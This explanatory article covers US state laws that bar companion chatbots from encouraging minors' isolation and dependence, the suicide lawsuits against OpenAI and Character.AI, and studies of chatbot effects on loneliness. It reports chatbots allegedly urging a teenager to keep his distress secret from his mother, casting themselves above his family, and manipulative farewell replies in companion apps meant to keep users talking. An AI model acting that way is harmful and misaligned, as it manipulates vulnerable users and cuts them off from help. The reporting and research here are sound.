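# The duty of chatbot operators not to encourage users' isolation from other people

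## What is the duty, and where did it come from?

Companion chatbots are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. American states began to regulate them in 2025, and many of the laws that followed in 2026 put a new duty on operators, the companies that run the chatbots. An operator must not let its chatbot encourage users to pull away from other people or to depend on the chatbot emotionally. Most of the laws impose this duty only when the user is a minor.

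The duty concerns isolating outputs, meaning messages that urge, reward or justify withdrawing from people or hiding things from them. Suppose a fifteen-year-old has talked to the same chatbot every evening for two months. She writes that she has fallen out with her best friend and might tell her mother about it. The chatbot replies that her mother will only take the friend's side, that nobody else knows her as well as it does, and that this can stay between the two of them. This reply is isolating, but a filter for sexual content and self-harm would let it through because it contains neither. If the chatbot had instead asked what she wanted to say to her mother, the reply would not have been isolating. Many messages fall somewhere in between. For example, "I'm always here if you want to talk" could come from a good helpline volunteer or from a product built to keep her typing.

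### Companion chatbots and their operators

Legislatures define companion chatbots differently, and the definition determines whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as one. New York's 2025 law, archived by AGORA as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines an AI companion by its purpose, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must also retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted emotional questions, and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The operator of a general assistant can therefore argue that it sells a research tool and never set out to simulate a relationship.

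That argument is much weaker in California, where the law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Its exemption for productivity and research covers only bots that have no other use, and people talk to ChatGPT about breakups as well as using it for work. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, compared the states' definitions in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). She concluded that the capability test in California and Washington may cover tutors and assistants even where companionship is not their primary function. Oregon's narrower definition is close to New York's.

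A good reason to prefer the wider definition is that most people who use a chatbot as a companion use one that isn't marketed as a companion. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, cites two findings that support this. In a 2025 British survey of teenagers, 79% had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concluded from this that the distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that happen to serve as companions is not meaningful for policy.

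I would be too quick to infer that the products are equally risky.

In a 2025 test that JCOTS describes, researchers posed as adolescents in a health crisis. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion products 22.2% of the time. A narrow definition that covers only companion products would include those that did worse in this test but leave out general-purpose chatbots, where most conversations happen.

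The operator is the person or company that makes a chatbot available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. For example, a small firm that rents a language model from a large developer and presents it as a character called Luna is Luna's operator. California's law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Oregon's and Washington's laws also cover anyone who controls access to one, which Gluck thinks may widen the scope slightly. It is less certain whether these laws cover a developer that only supplies the model, and JCOTS recommends that any Virginia law name developers as well as deployers.

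### Isolation, loneliness and dependence

Social isolation means having little contact with other people, which an observer could measure by counting visits, calls and shared meals. Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and the ones they want, and others can learn about it only by asking. A person can easily have one without the other. A widower who sees his brother once a week may be isolated but content, while a student in a crowded dormitory may be very lonely. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings, and being distressed when it is absent or when an update changes its manner. Someone could be dependent in this sense and still have dinner with friends every night.

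JCOTS distinguishes dependence from what it calls relational displacement, in which users replace human connections with chatbot conversations and their social networks shrink. (Displacement more generally means giving a chatbot time or disclosures that would otherwise have gone to people.) Legal categories are looser. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), three lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, group one set of provisions under emotional manipulation and dependency. Their example is a chatbot that discourages users from seeking help from adults, which is a form of isolation that could happen to a child with no emotional attachment to the chatbot.

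The looseness about what counts as isolation matters when people apply evidence to the laws. A chatbot might make a teenager less lonely at first but more isolated months later. A trial that measured only loneliness could then correctly report a benefit, while a survey that measured only hours spent with friends could correctly report a harm.

### Messages, design and outcomes

A legislature that wants to prevent all this can regulate what the chatbot writes, how the operator designs the product, or what happens to the user. New York's 2026 law regulates messages by barring outputs that encourage a minor "to self-isolate". It also regulates design. Under the text of New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not use personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier. This rule does not mention isolation, but it removes much of the memory on which a relationship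 would depend. Virginia's SB 796, which did not pass, addressed outcomes. As JCOTS summarises it, the bill would have required large operators to identify users who were developing emotional dependence and to reduce the risks to them.

These rules require very different evidence. A transcript is enough to show that a chatbot told a child to keep secrets from her parents. An investigator has to examine the product itself to show that it has a long memory or rewards daily visits. Proving that the chatbot caused a user's isolation requires following that person over time and ruling out other causes, such as a move to a new school. A product can also comply with one rule and break another, since a chatbot that never says anything to encourage isolation might still keep a boy up until two every morning.

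JCOTS favours rules on design over rules on content. Its options include a default model with limited sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) and an exit that takes no effort. The commission acknowledges that little evidence yet links particular design features to harm across a whole population, so its preference rests on plausible mechanisms and the experience with social media. Design and content are also harder to separate than the recommendation implies. New York's statute calls everything it bans a "design feature" but defines most of those features by the outputs they generate. This is hard to avoid with a language model because the operator's choices in training and instructing the model shape every sentence it produces.

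### How many people use chatbots this way

About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. Emotional uses are much less common. In the same survey, 10% of adults had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). JCOTS cites the survey for a figure of 14%, apparently by adding the two. That would count anyone who did both twice, so the share who did either is between 10% and 14%. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

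The best figures for teenagers come from another Pew study, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

People debating these laws often cite a much larger number from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and more than half used them at least a few times a month. If this and Pew's results were both taken literally, more teenagers would have used companions than chatbots of any kind. Most likely, the surveys asked different questions and many respondents counted ChatGPT as a companion. Pew's 12% is the better guide to how many teenagers seek the kind of support that concerns lawmakers, though some of the 16%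 who chat casually may come to seek it too. Neither number measures how many teenagers become isolated or dependent.

### From disclosure to dependence

New York passed the first of these laws in May 2025 as part of its state budget, and it took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The same rules apply to adults and children, and none of them prohibits encouraging isolation.

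California followed in October 2025 with SB 243. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first such law with protections specific to young people. It too requires a suicide protocol, and a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The break reminders partly address overuse, but SB 243 would not prohibit the reply to the fifteen-year-old.

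Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that same autumn. The bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), would have kept companion chatbots from children altogether if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Connecticut's 2026 law, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, similarly forbids offering a companion bot to minors if listed kinds of harmful interaction are reasonably foreseeable.

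By then bereaved families had begun to sue. JCOTS reports that OpenAI alone faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025. In 2026, legislators in more than 30 states introduced about 100 chatbot bills. Washington and Oregon enacted theirs in March, effective 1 January 2027, and Gluck describes them as a next generation of rules that extends to engagement and design. Emotional dependence and isolation first appeared in the statutes in this round. Most of the new provisions require "reasonable measures", which means the operator must take adequate precautions but need not prevent every bad output.

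Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws at the start of September 2026. All except New York and Rhode Island gave minors extra protection. JCOTS had counted sixteen states by the end of July, probably because it included chatbot laws of every kind.

California and New York then both went further. On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, and that OpenAI supported it. On 28 October Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law that bans encouraging self-isolation, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026),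 in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Gluck, who is unsure "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". It is unclear, for example, whether a chatbot may say "I'm always here if you want to talk".

Most of these duties protect only minors, partly for political reasons. A White House executive order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. American law has also long allowed more restrictions to protect children. The distinction between minors and adults is less clear in the evidence. JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both groups, and only limited research on minors in particular. The newer rules may cover some adults anyway. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators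 in California must either determine every user's age or apply the minors' protections to everyone. New York's 2026 law works similarly, so an adult whose age the operator has not checked should get the same protections as a minor.

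## What have chatbots done that cuts users off from other people?

Much of the political case for these laws rests on conversations that parents found on their children's devices after a death. The parents' lawyers quoted the worst passages in court, so these quotations can't show how often chatbots write such things. Researchers have to test the products to find that out.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

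Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at sixteen. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety by late autumn. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The Raines allege that during these months the chatbot worked to displace his relationships with family and friends.

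In some of the quoted exchanges, the chatbot places itself above a relative. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. On another day, Adam tried to get his mother to notice that he had hurt himself, but she said nothing, and ChatGPT told him he was not invisible to it.

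Other exchanges discouraged Adam from telling anyone, which is more serious because telling someone could have brought him help. Three days after the incident with his mother, he described a difficult conversation with her about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and the chatbot asked him not to. It offered to help him think about whom he could safely tell, but then added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us."

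OpenAI disputes the picture these excerpts give. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its answer to the suit that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using the chatbot. In a separate public statement, OpenAI objected that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that needed more context.

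The two sides disagree more about how ChatGPT affected Adam than about what it wrote. The Raines acknowledge that it responded to his explicit statements by gently suggesting that he reach out for help, though they add that it then continued the conversation. The number of referrals doesn't show that ChatGPT never isolated him, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line one day and advise a boy to keep something from his mother another day. Even if a jury found that ChatGPT did isolate Adam, jurors would still have to decide whether the isolation contributed to his death.

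Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with twelve similar suits at the end of January. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families lose their strict product liability claims, which don't require proof that OpenAI was careless. Isolation is not central to every suit. The Lebanese father, for instance, mainly alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death.

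### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The first prominent suit of this kind concerned Character.AI, an app on which people create characters and talk to them. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in Florida in October 2024 after the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of these characters. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), drawing on press reports, recounts that he became increasingly isolated from other people as his relationship with the repeatedly possessive chatbot intensified, and that he killed himself shortly after it asked him to "come home".

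ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that it understood him better than his family did, and a character playing a jealous girlfriend demands to be the only one. Both kinds of message can pull a child away from other people by competing with them, but a rule that covered only bad advice about parents would not apply to the jealous girlfriend.

Isolation was more central to another suit against Character Technologies. Knox and colleagues report that the plaintiffs accused the company's companion chatbots of alienating children from their parents, and that one chatbot allegedly hinted that a user should kill his parents.

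The judge in Garcia's case allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that chatbot output was protected speech, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no jury will hear the evidence on whether the chatbot isolated Sewell.

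### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), examined what happens when a user tries to leave. The researchers were looking for a behaviour they could count across many products.

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the app, but in one study they said goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companion chatbots. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% in the most engaged ones.

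The researchers audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand.

PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies to farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract calls the 1,200 farewells "real", although no users sent them. Someone who has talked to the same companion for months might meet more or less of this behavior.

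The researchers then tested most of the tactics on people. They had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the results alongside the audit's count of how often each tactic appeared.

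| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed after the goodbye | Average messages sent after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
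| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics at once.)

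All five tactics kept people longer, though not by much. The paper reports a fourteenfold increase in engagement, but the figure is that large because most people who got a neutral farewell just left. The most effective tactic held people for about a minute and a half. The participants had also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't show how long the same message would hold someone with a real reason to leave.

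When a chatbot hinted at "one more thing", people stayed out of curiosity. The pushier replies worked partly by making people angry enough to object, and many others stayed just to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant, whose chatbot had said it feared being left alone again, reassured it: "You have been more than enough".

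In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It apparently works without an established relationship, so new users are susceptible to it from their first evening.

A final experiment with 1,137 people suggests that customers would punish apps only for the crudest of these messages. Participants who read "I need you" or "No, you're not going" were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it than those who read a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" message, which had held people longest, did not make participants more inclined to do either. An operator that relied on complaints to find its worst messages would therefore remove the crude ones but miss the one that keeps people longest.

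None of the replies in the table tells a user to avoid anyone. Their link to isolation is that time spent with the chatbot can replace time with other people. The pleading and restraining replies come closest to the possessiveness that Garcia alleged. But the participants were all adults who used the chatbot once, and the study did not measure whether people who get such replies every night see less of their friends.

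### Why chatbots behave this way

De Freitas and colleagues did not establish why the apps behave this way. The developers might have instructed the models to discourage users from leaving, or the behaviour might have emerged unintentionally from training. The researchers also did not establish whether the designers know how common it is.

Knox and colleagues, who are computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and literary scholars mostly at the University of Texas at Austin, offer a wider set of possible causes. They call the pattern "high attachment anxiety", meaning that a companion is needy, protests when the user is away and reacts badly to mentions of other people. They say that their causal claims are untested hypotheses and that they drew some of their ideas from science fiction.

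One likely cause is that developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies, which makes the kinds of replies people prefer more common. A boy who complains that his father is unfair will probably prefer a reply that agrees with him to one that asks what his father was worried about. From many such ratings, a model can learn to side with the user, even though nobody wanted it to turn children against their parents. Knox and colleagues point out that sycophancy appears even when developers use carefully selected ratings from professionals. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, because it was flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger".

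Companies also have a financial incentive to keep people on companion apps, because longer use brings in more money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. The developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. But the farewell audit suggests that revenue isn't the whole explanation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and sold premium features, yet Chai tried to stop users from leaving less than a quarter as often as the other two. It also did so less often than Replika and Character.ai, which had no advertisements. The audit covered only six apps, too few to support a firm conclusion.

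A chatbot's persona may partly explain its clinging. An operator or user can instruct a model to play a particular character, and Character.AI hosts one called "possessive boyfriend". A user who picks that character has asked for jealousy. A model told only to play a devoted partner may also turn jealous, because the novels and forum posts in its training data contain so many jealous lovers. The audit's researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the clinging they recorded may have come from the characters rather than the apps' own instructions.

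Memory makes a chatbot more persuasive when it draws users away from other people. The Raines allege that ChatGPT stored intimate details about Adam to deepen his dependence on it. Whatever the purpose, ChatGPT could not plausibly have told him that it knew him better than his brother did if it had forgotten each conversation.

Knox and colleagues also note that current AI systems handle group conversations poorly, which gives people a reason to use a companion alone.

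### Design and accident

Some of this conduct was clearly accidental. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that he was not happily married and was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft was trying to launch a search engine, and this had no obvious benefit for the company.

Operators deliberately give their chatbots other features, including long memories, a warm manner and round-the-clock availability, though they can say that they do so because users like them. The dispute is over whether they also meant to create dependence. The Raines allege that OpenAI did, and that in May 2024 it instructed its model never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user brought up suicide. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard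 and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general also treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company tried to create dependence.

The alleged instruction could also have been well meant. The Raines complain that it replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm, but such a refusal may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. A rule's wording isn't enough to establish what its writers intended. That would take internal documents, such as a team's engagement targets or the test results it saw before a launch.

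Intent matters less once an operator knows what its product is doing. Flourish's record suggests that a companion app need not try to keep users from leaving. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). If that is right, operators can reduce these tendencies when they try. An operator that learns of such a problem and does nothing has chosen to let it continue, even if it began by accident.

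### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can demand internal documents that outside researchers lack. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. Honest answers would do much to show which of the behaviours above the companies designed and which they knew about.

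Of the six apps in the farewell audit, only Character.ai belongs to a company that received an order in the inquiry. The inquiry leaves out PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two that most often pressed users to stay. It also leaves out Replika, although advocates had separately complained to the FTC about that app. According to Knox and colleagues, the complaint describes "love bombing", in which the app overwhelms new users with declarations of love and need.

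The commission issued its orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The companies must reply to the commission but don't have to make their replies public. Such studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, more than two years after the new rules in Washington, Oregon and New York take effect.

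## Do experiments show that AI companions make people more isolated?

To find out how chatbots affect the people who use them, researchers assign people at random to different chatbots, or to some other activity, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups alike at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot. Internal documents may one day show what operators intended, but they can't show these effects.

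None of the main trials has found that a few weeks with a chatbot leaves people with less human contact on average. Some found effects that could reduce contact over a longer time, such as people growing attached to the chatbot or becoming less willing to patch up a quarrel. The trials were short, though, and they studied adults, while most of the laws protect minors.

### What the questionnaires measure

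Most of the trials use the same few questionnaires. The table shows the version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale that Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Other trials use a shorter version with eight items. A joint trial by MIT and OpenAI used the two questionnaires about the chatbot itself.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | What people report | Scoring |
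|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | How often they feel, for example, "I am no longer close to anyone" | 20 items from 0 (never) to 3 (often), for a total of 0 to 60 |
| Lubben Social Network Scale (short version) | Social isolation | How many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, can confide in, and could ask for help, and then the same for friends | 6 items from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), for a total of 0 to 30; below 12 suggests isolation |
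| Affective Dependence Scale | Emotional dependence | How much they need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it | Average from 1 to 5 |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Compulsive use | Whether they use the chatbot compulsively, at the expense of their health and social life | Average from 1 to 5 |

The Lubben scale comes closest to measuring isolation, but it is too coarse to detect many of the changes that worry lawmakers. If a man used to see his sister every Sunday and now sees her once a month, his answer about her would not change. His score would fall only if he lost touch with her altogether, or no longer felt able to confide in her or ask her for help. All four questionnaires also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. None of the trials checked the answers by counting calls or visits.

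Researchers often express results in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium.

### Relief after a conversation

The evidence most favourable to companions comes from experiments on loneliness by a team including Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of farewells. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises them. People felt less lonely after talking to a companion than after watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard.

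In a week-long version, people got this relief every day, but it did not build up. De Freitas therefore calls it acute rather than durable. A companion in these experiments worked somewhat like a painkiller, which can relieve pain with each dose but does not treat the cause.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia ran a two-week trial to test whether daily conversations reduce loneliness for longer. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot built to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

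Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Petrova (2026) writes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they also felt less isolated than the journal writers. The chatbot, Sam, was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

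De Freitas questions how fair the comparison was. The human partners had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. In a thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) concluded only that a human peer "may be more effective". Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, pointed out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone with fewer, such as an isolated elderly person.

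The trial did not show that Sam made anyone lonelier, but it suggests that what a student loses by talking to a chatbot depends on what the conversation replaces. A student who chats with Sam instead of texting a classmate misses a conversation that would have made her less lonely, while one who chats with Sam instead of writing in a journal loses nothing.

Psychologists disagree about what the chatbot lacks. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people who talk to a chatbot don't feel known by another person, which is hard to reconcile with De Freitas's finding that they feel heard. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, suspects that people also need to give support. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person.

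At least one longer study had a better result. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than those given nothing, and felt more connected to their university. The product's design may partly explain the better result, but a companion can also outperform nothing more easily than it can outperform another student.

### Several weeks with a companion

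Guingrich and Graziano, psychologists at Princeton, randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a chatbot that people use for companionship, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and on average they completed the task 6.6 days a week.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on statements such as "I feel I belong in my community". They also did not differ in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships with family and friends.

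This is weak evidence that Replika has no effect, because the trial was small. It ended with 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the other. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller change in either direction.

The Replika users differed from the others in one way. After one week and after two, they reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against about 1.5 for the word-game players. By the end of the third week, the gap had disappeared. If Replika had satisfied people's need for company, they should have wanted it less. The result could mean that the chatbot encouraged people to look for human company or left them wanting something they weren't getting.

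People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. But their social health scores did not differ from those of people who saw it as less humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano could assign people to use Replika but not to see it as humanlike, so this pattern doesn't establish that the perception changed anyone's relationships.

In a much larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers wanted to vary how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with users but leave its other abilities unchanged.

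To do this, they altered the model's internal calculations. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the vector, the altered model continues its calculation from

*h* + λ*v*.

The chatbot joked, talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user when λ was positive, but was formal and distant when λ was negative. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five values of λ between −1 and +1. They also randomized whether the participant discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

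At the end of the month, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on social health than people who had talked to the cold ones. The data were reasonably compatible with differences from −0.02 to 0.10 (the 95% confidence interval). So a warm manner probably did little or nothing, on average, to harm or help people's social lives over four weeks.

This is the most precise result available, but it relies on a social health score that combines the UCLA and Lubben questionnaires. The researchers merged them because answers to the two were closely related. However, if a chatbot made people feel less lonely while they lost touch with friends, the two changes could partly cancel out in the score.

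The warm and cold groups both used a chatbot, so comparing them can't reveal an effect that both kinds of chatbot have. The researchers therefore ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. But they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparing the trials gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either one.

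### Attachment to the chatbot

Kirk and colleagues found clearer effects on how people felt about the chatbot itself. On scales from 0 to 100, users of the warm versions felt 10 points more understood than users of the cold ones and were 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, they grew sadder at the end of conversations, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers compare this with addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

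The researchers sorted participants into four profiles according to whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of developing dependence. But everyone had to fit one of the four profiles, so this doesn't mean that 23% were clinically dependent. Comparing the groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this profile. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

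Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance on the chatbot by almost 9 points, while giving the chatbot a warm manner raised it by less than 3. People who discussed personal matters also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A law that made chatbots less affectionate would therefore leave this source of reliance in place, since people would still bring them their problems.

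Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, close to the peak.

Participants noticed when the chatbot had a memory, but surprisingly, this mostly did not change how attached they became or how they felt after a month. Warm versions without memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones. This is some reason not to expect much from New York's twelve-hour limit on the use of minors' personal information. But a month of short conversations gives a chatbot much less to remember than Adam Raine gave ChatGPT.

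### Why heavy use is a different question

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which was run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or about anything the participant liked). All nine resulting groups used ChatGPT.

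The trial had no group that did something other than use ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. It can compare the effects of different kinds of use. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The most often repeated finding is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and more likely to use it compulsively, and socialised less with other people. The trial was randomised, but the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and the type of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the finding doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes.

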